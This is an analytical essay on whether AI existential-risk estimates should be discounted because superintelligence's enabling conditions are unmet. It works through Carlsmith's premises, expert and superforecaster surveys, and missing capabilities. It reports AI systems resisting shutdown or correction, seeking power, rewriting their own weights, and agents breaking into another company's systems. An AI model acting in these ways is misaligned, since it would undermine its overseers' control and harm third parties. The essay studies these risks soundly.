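# Should existential-risk estimates for superintelligence be discounted because its conditions are not yet met?

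## The argument for a discount and the terms it uses

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its own future. People who estimate it usually give a probability of catastrophe within some forecast period, for example by 2100. Most of the concern is about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system. Some critics conclude that the estimates are too high and should be discounted, because superintelligence would need things that today's AI lacks, perhaps a new architecture or an ability to improve AI without human help.

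The argument is invalid in that form. The critic can repair it by adding a premise about the future, but that premise is much harder to establish than any claim about today's models.

### Good's explosion and Bostrom's chain

The worry goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he imagined a machine good enough at design that people could have it design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, ending in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. Good gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than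 people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The machine would be the last invention anyone needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Two terms in current use come from this passage. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in capability driven by recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement could happen without an intelligence explosion, because the gains from each round might be small. The philosopher David Thorstad calculates in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold.

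Good's proviso about docility got little attention for decades, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom made it central to his argument. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014) quotes the 1965 passage in full and remarks that the early AI researchers mostly never considered that their work might be risky. In Thorstad's summary, the argument that Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky built on the proviso runs roughly as follows. Self-improving AI reaches superintelligence quickly, in anywhere from minutes to a few years. This speed lets one project pull ahead of all the others, and its system becomes able to impose its will on the whole world. Nothing guarantees that its will is benign, because according to the "orthogonality thesis" a system's level of intelligence does not determine its final goals. The "instrumental convergence thesis" adds that systems with very different final goals have reason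 to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources. People who then try to switch the system off or correct it meet resistance from something much cleverer than they are.

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a university reconstruction, states the conclusion that catastrophe is a "plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion, which is "itself a serious possibility". The risk therefore depends on both the chance that superintelligence arrives and the chance that it goes badly if it does. Unmet conditions affect the chance that it arrives.

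### Where the definitions slip

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, but writers set different thresholds. The expert surveys that Bostrom reports asked about machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, starts from the intelligence of an average human and reserves "superintelligence" for AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The choice of definition affects any argument from missing conditions, because a condition might be necessary for superintelligence in Chalmers's sense but unnecessary for AI that merely outdoes every human expert.

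"Existential risk" is also used inconsistently. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both camps use it interchangeably with "catastrophic" and "extreme" risk, and proposed keeping it mainly for human extinction. Bostrom's older definition also includes the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential, which is closer to the sense given at the start. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves also objects to equating existential catastrophe with extinction. Greaves argues that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only at the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe is dying out early. Two people with different estimates may therefore be estimating the risk of different outcomes, and a discount will not resolve that difference.

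### The argument in premises

Set out step by step, the case for a discount looks like this:

1. The catastrophe requires superintelligence.
2. Superintelligence requires certain enabling conditions.
3. Those conditions are absent today.
4. So people should cut their estimates of the risk.

The opening premise is only partly true. Swoboda and colleagues describe a separate route to extinction, through accidents and misuse, that doesn't require superintelligence. For instance, a small group could use AI to make a pathogen worse than any natural one. Thorstad also notes a newer family of arguments in which AI disempowers humanity by fairly ordinary means, such as hacking, money and social influence. Thorstad finds these arguments underdeveloped, but anyone whose estimate includes such routes can discount only the part that depends on superintelligence.

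The word "requires" in the next premise also needs care, because there may be several ways to build a superintelligence. Chalmers, for example, argues that closely simulating a human brain would produce human-level AI even if other methods fail. Closing a gap is an enabling condition for superintelligence only if the gap blocks every path.

Suppose, though, that all three premises hold. What follows is that superintelligence will not cause a catastrophe today. An estimate for 2100 covers more than seventy years, and a thing absent in 2026 may be present in 2035. To reach the conclusion the critic has to add something like this:

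> The conditions will stay unmet for the whole forecast period, or at least until too little of it remains for superintelligence to follow.

The last clause accounts for the time the later steps take. Surveys in Bostrom's book asked how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, and the combined answers put the chance at 10 percent within two years and 75 percent within thirty. Bostrom expected it sooner, but if the respondents were right, AI that first reached human level in 2095 might well not become superintelligent by 2100.

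Few critics would say they are certain of the extra premise, that nobody will supply the missing pieces in time, and a merely probable premise supports a smaller discount than one might expect. If *q* is the probability that the premise is true, the chance of a catastrophe through superintelligence within the period is at most 1 − *q*. A critic who is 70 percent sure of the premise can therefore limit the risk to at most 30 percent, which alone gives no reason to lower an estimate of 10 percent. To bring the estimate below 1 percent this way, the critic would have to be more than 99 percent sure of the premise.

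The critic can argue more modestly that the absence of the conditions today is evidence that they will stay absent, and that the estimate has not yet taken this evidence into account. If both claims are true, the critic can justify some discount without being nearly certain that the conditions will stay absent for the rest of the century. But if the person who made the estimate already allowed for what AI lacked, discounting the estimate again counts the same fact twice.

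### Unmet, not soon, never

Much of the confusion comes from conflating three claims: that the conditions are unmet, that nobody will meet them soon, and that nobody can ever meet them. Inspecting current systems can settle the first claim, though the answer soon becomes outdated. The second is a forecast and needs to specify a date. The third needs an argument that meeting the conditions is impossible in principle, like those some philosophers have made about minds and machines.

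Chalmers's 2010 paper illustrates the difference between "not yet", "not soon" and "never". Chalmers thought that software was the main bottleneck and that no one had "come close" to finding the right algorithms, so the condition was unmet. Chalmers would also have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but put its probability before 2100 at over one half and answered the arguments for "never". The paper's premises include the claim that AI will come "before long", which Chalmers took to mean within centuries, unless disaster, disinclination or deliberate prevention stops it.

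Published lists of objections do not always separate the claims. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, classifies "Too Far" and "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI" as objections about priorities, and "Superintelligence is Impossible" as a technical objection. The distinction is useful, although whether a path exists looks like a technical question too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used the scheme in a survey of AI experts, who rated their agreement with statements such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". That statement combines a forecast with a judgement about what deserves worry, so an expert who expects AGI in sixty years but worries about it now has to disagree, as does one who expects it in three years.

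The inference that has drawn the sharpest replies is that conditions not yet met will never be met. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) compares it to pointing at the faults of a dumbwaiter to prove that nobody will ever build high-speed elevators for skyscrapers. The comparison works against "never" but not against "not soon", since a dumbwaiter's faults might be quite good evidence that the skyscraper elevator is a long way off. Bostrom's remark about the field's record has the same limits. AI researchers had been predicting human-level machines about twenty years ahead since the 1940s, and Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Bostrom observes that these failed predictions do not imply that AI is impossible. They are still a reason to be wary of the next confident date, and Bostrom was wary, judging that the surveyed experts gave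 too little probability to late arrival.

### Two kinds of discount, and a third thing that is neither

A discount can mean lowering the probability, say from 10 percent to 4, or keeping the probability and giving the risk less weight in policy, with less money, less urgency or a lower place on the agenda. A person can accept either without the other. Bostrom thought that the prospect would deserve "the utmost seriousness" even at a "moderately small probability", so a large cut in the estimate need not lower its priority much. Someone can also keep the estimate at 10 percent and doubt that there is much to do yet. Thorstad makes this case for distant threats, arguing that safety work aimed at today's systems may be useless for whatever replaces them, as work on the logic-based expert systems of the past might be for deep learning, and that later generations may be better informed and have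 more money to spend.

Time discounting, by contrast, is the economist's practice of valuing later harms less than present ones, however likely those harms are. At 3 percent a year, a harm thirty years away counts for about 41 percent as much as the same harm today. People confuse it with the other two because a missing condition often means delay. If the delay moves a possible catastrophe from 2040 to 2070 and changes nothing else, the probability of catastrophe by 2100 stays the same. Anyone who still treats the risk as smaller should say whether they are time discounting or counting on the extra years for preparation.

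### Who defends the discount

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, is a recent defender of the discount and calls for both a lower probability and a shift of governance towards present harms. Thorstad's position is more careful. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, and accepts that an intelligence explosion is physically possible, but doubts the sustained, accelerating growth that the explosion needs. Thorstad thinks such growth would be extraordinary and so deserves low credence until its advocates produce correspondingly strong evidence. This is an attempt to supply the missing premise, because it gives reasons why progress would stall later instead of relying on what is absent now.

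Some sceptics who are sometimes counted as supporting the discount make a different argument. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" because she thought a superintelligent system would care about human values. Her doubt is about what happens after superintelligence arrives. Swoboda and colleagues also examine the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, which is about how much weight the risk should get in policy, and a "checkpoints" argument about chances to intervene along the way.

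Bostrom, Chalmers, and Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy oppose the discount. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent sceptics by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author, concludes that the hypothesis of an intelligence explosion still deserves "serious attention" in both weak and strong forms. That conclusion is compatible with a fairly low probability. Much of the disagreement with Thorstad is about how improbable accelerating growth is before anyone looks at the evidence, and so how much evidence it takes to believe in it.

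Someone who holds an estimate and is wondering whether to lower it has these questions to answer, in this order:

1. Does the estimate already allow for the chance that superintelligence comes late or never?
2. Which conditions are in fact missing from the way developers build and train today's models?
3. How far can AI already improve AI?
4. How soon could somebody meet a condition that is still missing, and would there be any warning?
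5. What should a reader do with experts who know the field and disagree?
6. How much should a probability count in a decision when it is itself so uncertain?
7. Which protective measures have to start now, and which can wait for signs?
8. When, after all that, is a discount justified, and how large can it be?

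## Checking whether an estimate already allows for the missing conditions

Before cutting an estimate because superintelligence may not arrive, its holder should check whether the number already contains that doubt. The check is easiest after splitting the estimate into parts:

> probability of catastrophe in the period = (probability that superintelligence arrives in the period × probability of catastrophe given that arrival) + risk from lesser AI

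"Lesser AI" means any AI short of superintelligence, including systems that people misuse. Each possible catastrophe counts toward only one of the two terms, depending on which kind of system causes it.

Someone might give superintelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2100 and think that, if it does, the chance of catastrophe by then is 20 percent. Leaving aside the risk from lesser AI, their estimate is 10 percent. The critic who is 70 percent sure that the conditions will stay unmet can lower this estimate by disputing the chance of arrival. If the holder comes to agree, that chance falls to at most 30 percent and the estimate to at most 6 percent. The superintelligence part of an estimate shrinks in proportion to the chance of arrival, if the chance of catastrophe given arrival stays the same.

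### Which kind of estimate it is

The 20 percent in this example is a conditional estimate, the probability of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives. The 10 percent is unconditional, because it already includes the chance that superintelligence never arrives. People quote both kinds as "the risk from AI", and some survey questions mix the two wordings.

Anyone who holds a conditional estimate has to multiply it by the chance that superintelligence arrives before using it as a forecast. This is ordinary arithmetic, hardly a discount. Multiplying an unconditional estimate by that chance counts the same doubt twice. Suppose the person with the 10 percent estimate halves it because there is "only an even chance that superintelligence comes at all". The 10 percent already includes that even chance, so the resulting 5 percent treats arrival as only 25 percent likely, when the person believes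 it is 50 percent likely.

Many people estimate the risk by feel and can't say whether their number is conditional on superintelligence arriving. They can ask what number they would give if they learned that superintelligence will definitely arrive in, say, 2060. If the number stays the same, either it was already conditional or they were already almost certain of arrival. They can also ask what number they would give if they learned that nobody will build superintelligence before 2100, which is their estimate of the risk from lesser AI.

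That last term is hard to fill in, because surveys of nearer-term harm mostly use much lower thresholds. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers. According to the team's announcement, *New paper*, the experts saw more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years from 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk if business continues as usual. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, and humanity would survive either, so the 10 percent can't go into the formula. The study is some evidence that experts think serious harm could come before superintelligence, but anyone with an estimate still has to judge how much of that harm could become existential.

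The size of a discount depends on how much of the estimate comes from lesser AI. If lesser AI accounts for 2 percentage points of a 10 percent estimate, halving the chance of superintelligence lowers the total to 6 percent instead of 5.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, shows the parts of its estimate more openly than most published estimates do. The estimate concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over people would help those plans. Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six premises, assuming each time that the earlier ones were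 true.

Two years later, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, about the same premises. Carlsmith published their combined answers next to his own.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
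| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways (over $1 trillion of damage) | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | about 5% | about 0.2% |
| Overall probability given | about 5% | 1% |

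Multiplying Carlsmith's last five figures gives 7.9 percent, his estimate of the probability of this kind of catastrophe by 2070 if APS systems become feasible by then. Multiplying that by 65 percent, his probability that they will become feasible by then, gives his unconditional estimate of 5.1 percent.

A reader who thinks that missing conditions make APS systems much less likely by 2070 should lower the first figure, 65 percent, and leave the others as they are, at least to begin with. Lowering it to 20 percent gives a final estimate of about 1.6 percent. Carlsmith said that going below 10 percent on timing would seem "weirdly confident" to him, and 10 percent gives about 0.8 percent. Multiplying the finished 5.1 percent by 20 percent would be a mistake. It gives about 1 percent, which implies that APS systems have a 13 percent chance of arriving (20 percent of 65) instead of the 20 percent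 the reader intended.

Carlsmith also took the missing conditions into account. In 2021 he judged that the AI systems of the time lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. He attributed this partly to the limits of what developers could then build, and thought it might also indicate which systems would matter economically. His 65 percent estimate drew on other people's forecasts, including a model by Ajeya Cotra that extrapolated from machine learning trends and put more than 65 percent on "transformative AI" by 2070. The shortcomings of AI in 2021 are therefore not an objection to his estimate. A critic needs evidence that Carlsmith didn't have, or a reason to think he weighed the evidence badly. He invited readers who disagreed with his forecasts to substitute their own numbers.

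Readers who do so need to check which milestone they are forecasting, because the choice can change the probability a great deal. In the Good Judgment project, the superforecasters gave an 80 percent chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40 percent chance of AGI by then. Carlsmith notes that an APS system, unlike Bostrom's superintelligence, need not outperform humans in every strategically relevant domain. If a condition is necessary only for superintelligence, its absence is no reason to lower the probability of his first premise.

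They also gave a conditional estimate, a 6 percent chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI exists by 2070. Quoting the 6 percent as their overall forecast leaves out the chance that AGI exists by 2070. Multiplying by that chance, 40 percent, gives 2.4 percent, which still omits any catastrophe from AGI that first appears between 2070 and 2200.

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith about the first three premises, including the one about timing. Their overall figure is lower because they thought that, once the systems existed, people would probably contain the damage, and that a loss of power might not be an existential catastrophe. Their lower figure therefore does not support a discount for missing conditions.

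*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives serious reasons for such doubts by listing gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would be disastrous. One is that AI systems might pursue goals in a limited way, for example by running a company's strategy without trying to take control of everything that could help. Another is that a future shaped by an AI whose values differ slightly from ours might be no worse than one shaped by another human's values. A reader who finds these points convincing can lower the conditional estimate without taking a view on when superhuman AI will arrive.

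However, which factor a doubt belongs to depends on how the estimate defines arrival. If "arrival" means very capable AI of any kind, Grace's first doubt comes after arrival. In Carlsmith's scheme, it belongs partly to the first two premises, because an APS system by definition plans in pursuit of objectives. A reader can count the doubt in either place, as long as they count it only once.

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10 percent, without new figures for the separate premises. Greater confidence about timing can't explain the whole increase. Even if APS systems were certain by 2070, his other premises would give 7.9 percent, and he had allowed only another point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the six premises. He must also have become more worried about what follows the systems' arrival, or about those other scenarios. In the original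 report, low and high values for each premise gave results from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. A discount from 5.1 percent to 1.6 percent stays within both ranges.

### Whether long chains give answers that are too low

Multiplying many probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares objected that people try to look reasonably uncertain at each step, so the estimate for an argument with *n* steps tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ whatever its subject. That is about 1.5 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent is between the two, and Soares suspected that it came mostly from the method.

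Part of the trouble is that each probability should assume all the earlier premises came true, which people find hard to imagine. If misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, much else has probably gone wrong too, so the later probabilities should be higher. In reply to Soares, Carlsmith said he had been thinking of revising the fifth premise for this reason.

Carlsmith had already acknowledged the problem in the original report. He also described the result as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if some premise were false. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. As he admitted, this is weak reassurance because he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

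Carlsmith also defended the method, because some predictions really do require several separate things to happen. His example was being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Nobody should raise the probability of that to make up for the number of steps. The steps should match the real divisions in the argument. Carlsmith thought the intuitive case for AI risk had at least two such parts: AI has to arrive, and everyone has to die as a result. The formula at the start of this section makes nearly the same division, so Soares's objection applies less to it than to a six-step chain.

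Soares's figures for a three-premise version were 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. If Soares lowered the timing figure from 85 to 20 percent, the result would still be 18 percent. Lowering Carlsmith's timing figure to 20 percent gives 1.6 percent. Two people can therefore agree about the missing conditions and still give estimates that differ by a factor of eleven.

The objection to long chains also applies to the case for a discount. A critic might list five things that AI lacks, give each an even chance of being developed by 2070, and conclude that superintelligence has about a 3 percent chance of arriving by then. That calculation treats the five as independent, so the right figure could be much higher if the same research or the same increase in computing power would supply several of them together. It could be higher still if superintelligence does not need all five.

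### How late arrival changes the danger

The calculations so far have changed the chance that superintelligence arrives and held the conditional estimate fixed. This is a simplification, because the date of arrival also affects how dangerous superintelligence is.

Delay gives people longer to work out how to make AI safe. Most of the hope in Soares's estimate came from the possibility of having more time than expected, and he told Carlsmith he would give much better odds if AGI came after 2070. Carlsmith, who was more optimistic about safety research, also said that fifty years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim at.

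But the rest of the world changes too. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system could use extra computing power to run faster or to run many copies of itself, and that it could control automated factories, laboratories and weapons more easily than ones that need human workers. There may be much more computing power and automation by the time anyone builds APS systems. If the missing piece is an idea and someone finds it in 2065, they could immediately run it on the hardware added over the next forty years, as well as what exists today.

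The size of the discount also depends on which arrivals the critic thinks are unlikely. Ruling out early arrivals leaves mostly late ones, with more time for preparation. If the critic instead thinks steady progress will fall short and allows only for a surprise breakthrough, the remaining cases are those with the least warning. Suppose again that the chance of arrival in Carlsmith's estimate falls to 20 percent. If the conditional estimate stayed at 7.9 percent, the risk would be 1.6 percent. It would be 1 percent if the extra time lowered the conditional estimate to 5 percent, and 2.4 percent if more hardware and less warning raised it to 12 percent. Nobody has good data on the size of either effect, so 1.6 percent is best read as the middle of a range.

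The end date of the forecast also matters. If a missing condition delays superintelligence until 2120, its risk belongs in an estimate for 2200 but not in one for 2100. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), suggests that some disagreements are partly about timing. One group, already concerned about AI, put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. The gap was much smaller over longer horizons, but the long-range questions also covered a broader set of harms, so timing explains only some of the narrowing.

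### Slow and rapid progress in the LEAP survey

The same institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has asked how the risk depends on the speed of progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who answer forecasting questions every month. In Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel's experts, superforecasters and members of the public about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They answered separately for different states of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

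Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are not estimates of existential risk, because humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its population and could permanently lose control of its future with far fewer deaths. The answers also depend heavily on the threshold. The median expert in the same wave gave a 62 percent chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

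Both rows of the table are conditional, so a report that experts expect a 10 percent chance of catastrophe leaves out the condition that progress is rapid. Lowering the 2 percent because progress may be slow applies the condition a second time.

To get an unconditional figure, the reader has to weight each row by its probability. If progress must match one row or the other and the reader gives rapid progress an even chance, the figure for 2100 is half of 10 percent plus half of 2 percent, or 6 percent. If the missing conditions persuade the reader to lower the chance of rapid progress to 10 percent, the estimate becomes 1 percent plus 1.8 percent, or 2.8 percent. The chance of rapid progress has then fallen by four-fifths, but the estimate has fallen by only slightly more than half.

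The estimate can't fall below 2 percent this way, even if the reader rules out rapid progress. The slow scenario describes the world in 2030, and AI could still become superintelligent in the seventy years after that. The 2 percent presumably includes some of that risk, along with the risk from less capable AI. To go lower, the reader would have to argue that the conditions will stay unmet long after 2030, and the experts' answers to this question can't show whether they will.

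The rows also differ for reasons beyond the chance of very capable AI. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

The two-way split in this illustration is too simple, because LEAP also has a moderate scenario. The Wave 9 report gives catastrophe figures only for slow and rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the panel's first results from 2025, gives an average of 23 percent for rapid progress by 2030 and 28 percent for slow progress, leaving about half for moderate progress. With those weights, the combined catastrophe figure for 2100 would be about 3.8 percent if moderate progress were as safe as slow progress, and about 7.8 percent if it were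 as dangerous as rapid progress.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that panelists predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The 23 percent is the share they expected to choose "rapid". An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of a divided panel to choose it. *Introducing LEAP* described the figure as the chance that experts give to rapid progress, wording the LEAP team has since corrected. The panel has also given dates for AGI, in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, but these aren't probabilities for the scenarios either.

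Even if the weights were right, multiplying medians could produce an estimate that none of the experts holds, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the next. Suppose three experts give rapid progress a chance of 10, 50 and 90 percent, and put the risk of catastrophe in that case at 10, 2 and 40 percent respectively, with no risk otherwise. The median chance is 50 percent and the median risk is 10 percent, which multiply to 5 percent. But the experts' own unconditional estimates are 1, 1 and 36 percent, with a median of 1 percent.

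The discrepancy can be large in practice. The superforecasters' combined figures for Carlsmith's premises multiply to 0.2 percent, but they gave 1 percent when asked for the overall probability. The 6 percent and the 2.8 percent therefore only illustrate how far an estimate might move. Readers who want to discount their own estimate would do better to use their own probability for each part, since one person's probabilities combine exactly if they are consistent.

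## Checking the conditions in how models are built and trained

Critics who argue for a lower probability of superintelligence usually point to large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and coding agents. Developers first train these models to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. They then reward the models for good answers, and after release they mostly leave the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. The critics say this approach lacks things that no amount of extra data or computing power will supply.

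Many AI researchers held a version of this view in early 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for its panel on the future of AI research, and 76 percent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI (AAAI, 2025). *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 67 percent of the respondents were academics and 19 percent were company staff.

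The finding has no date, so someone who expects a new method to produce AGI in 2028 and someone who expects no AGI this century could both answer "very unlikely". "Current approaches" also meant those of early 2025 at the latest. The panel's list of gaps is more useful for checking the conditions. According to a summary by the news site The Decoder, AI systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously, lacked a human-like memory for events, and were weak at causal reasoning and at dealing with the real world.

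The criticisms since then reduce to five main conditions. Deciding in advance what would meet each one helps prevent critics from raising the standard after every success.

| Condition | What would show that somebody has met it |
|---|---|
| Learning continually after training | A deployed system gets better at an unfamiliar job over months, from its own experience, without engineers retraining it and without losing older skills |
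| A causal model of the physical world | A robot handles household tasks it never trained on, after about as much practice as a person needs |
| Reliability on easy tasks | On fresh easy questions, asked repeatedly and in several versions, a system slips no more often than careful adults |
| Generalising beyond the training data | A system introduces a concept that specialists adopt because it explains things, and no person chose the problem or the approach |
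| Progress where no automatic check exists | Training makes a model better at strategy or scientific judgement, as later events and experts who don't know the author both confirm |

### Learning after release

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) contrasts deployed AI models, which "learn essentially nothing", with children, who decide when to watch, when to experiment and what to pay attention to. Engineers collect the models' data and choose their training methods, and they build a new model when the old one no longer fits its surroundings. A larger training set can't solve this, because real life keeps changing and always contains cases that the data missed. Dupoux and colleagues propose a design in which one part learns by observing, another learns by acting, and a controller switches between them.

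The best evidence on the other side is Liu's (2026) experiment in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. Liu gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its own graded answers, and a way to run itself. The model diagnosed a failure and edited the weights responsible, without the usual training. Its accuracy on problems it had never seen rose by 6.6 percentage points, and kept rising over eight consecutive sessions. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself that could solve almost nothing, restoring over 80 percent of the original accuracy on unfamiliar image tasks.

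Someone still had to supply the graded answers, and eight sessions are much less than a year in a job, so the condition remains unmet under the table's test. But it is now hard to argue that a language model's weights have to stay frozen. In one model family, the smaller models made no edit or broke themselves, and only the largest succeeded. In this case at least, a bigger model of the same kind supplied something that was missing.

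Superintelligence might not require the ability to learn on the job. A company that retrains its model every few months already has a system that learns, though slowly and with people's help. A model that beat the best humans at virtually every cognitive task when it was released would be a superintelligence then, even if its knowledge later became outdated. But work that depends on local knowledge gained over months, such as running a particular firm, is harder to do without learning on the job. Notes that an agent writes and later rereads may or may not be a good enough substitute.

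Meeting this condition could also raise the other part of the estimate, the probability of catastrophe once superintelligence exists, because a model that rewrites itself after release is no longer the model its developer tested.

### A causal model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, is the best-known advocate of this condition. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which has reportedly raised $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). The company is building "world models", which learn enough about how the world behaves to predict what an action would do.

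LeCun argues that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese report on a recent interview, includes his supporting calculation. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At about three bytes per token, that is a little under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second to the brain, for a total of a little over 100 terabytes. So a small child has taken in as much data through the eyes alone as the largest models take in from text.

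The calculation shows that text is a small sample of experience, but it doesn't measure how much experience intelligence needs. Each moment of vision is nearly the same as the last, while writing is already condensed. Children born blind learn to reason about causes without any of those 100 terabytes. Developers now train leading models on images and video as well as text. To support a discount, LeCun has to show that adding this data to the same kind of model isn't enough.

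*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that predicting every pixel is a poor goal because the physical world is so detailed and random. It says a system should instead predict a compact summary of the situation, which leaves out details such as the flicker of each leaf and keeps what matters for planning. In IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), LeCun adds that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics because they are predictable sequences, unlike most of the real world. He points out that nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours.

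Dupoux and colleagues also point out that a system that only observes struggles to tell correlation from causation. It may notice that barometers fall before storms but be unable to tell whether pushing the needle down would bring rain. It has to act to find out. This problem affects learning from video as much as learning from text. It affects coding agents less, because they can change a program, run it and see what happens, though what they learn that way is mostly about software.

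Tests of physical reasoning give LeCun some support. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on experiments from 100 published papers, finds that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human judgements worst in physical reasoning. Its answers explained on average 33 percent of the variation in people's answers in experiments with images and 24 percent in those with video. These figures measure how closely the model's answers resemble people's, and a model can differ from people by being right. But in the experiments where this could be checked, the model was generally more humanlike where it was more accurate.

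The condition is probably unmet, but whether superintelligence needs it depends on the definition. If "virtually all cognitive tasks" includes planning an experiment or a building site, a superintelligence needs a good grasp of physical causes, but it doesn't need to be able to load a dishwasher. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves argue that an AI can be superhuman without being general, and that the same system should not fold both proteins and laundry. Clumsy robots are therefore weaker evidence of safety, because an AI specialized in hacking or virology could be dangerous even if it couldn't do household chores.

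LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, partly because he thinks AI can be controlled. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and LeCun blamed "leaky and horribly designed" test environments, a failure he thinks developers could have prevented. His argument is a reason to lower the probability of catastrophe given very capable AI, but it has no bearing on when such AI will arrive. The incident also shows that agents can do real harm without the world models LeCun considers necessary.

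### Reliability on easy tasks

Models that solve research problems also make elementary mistakes. Melanie Mitchell has long warned against reading too much into high test scores, because a model can get the right answer by a shortcut that fails when the question changes slightly. If she is right, the remedy is to test models on several versions of the same question.

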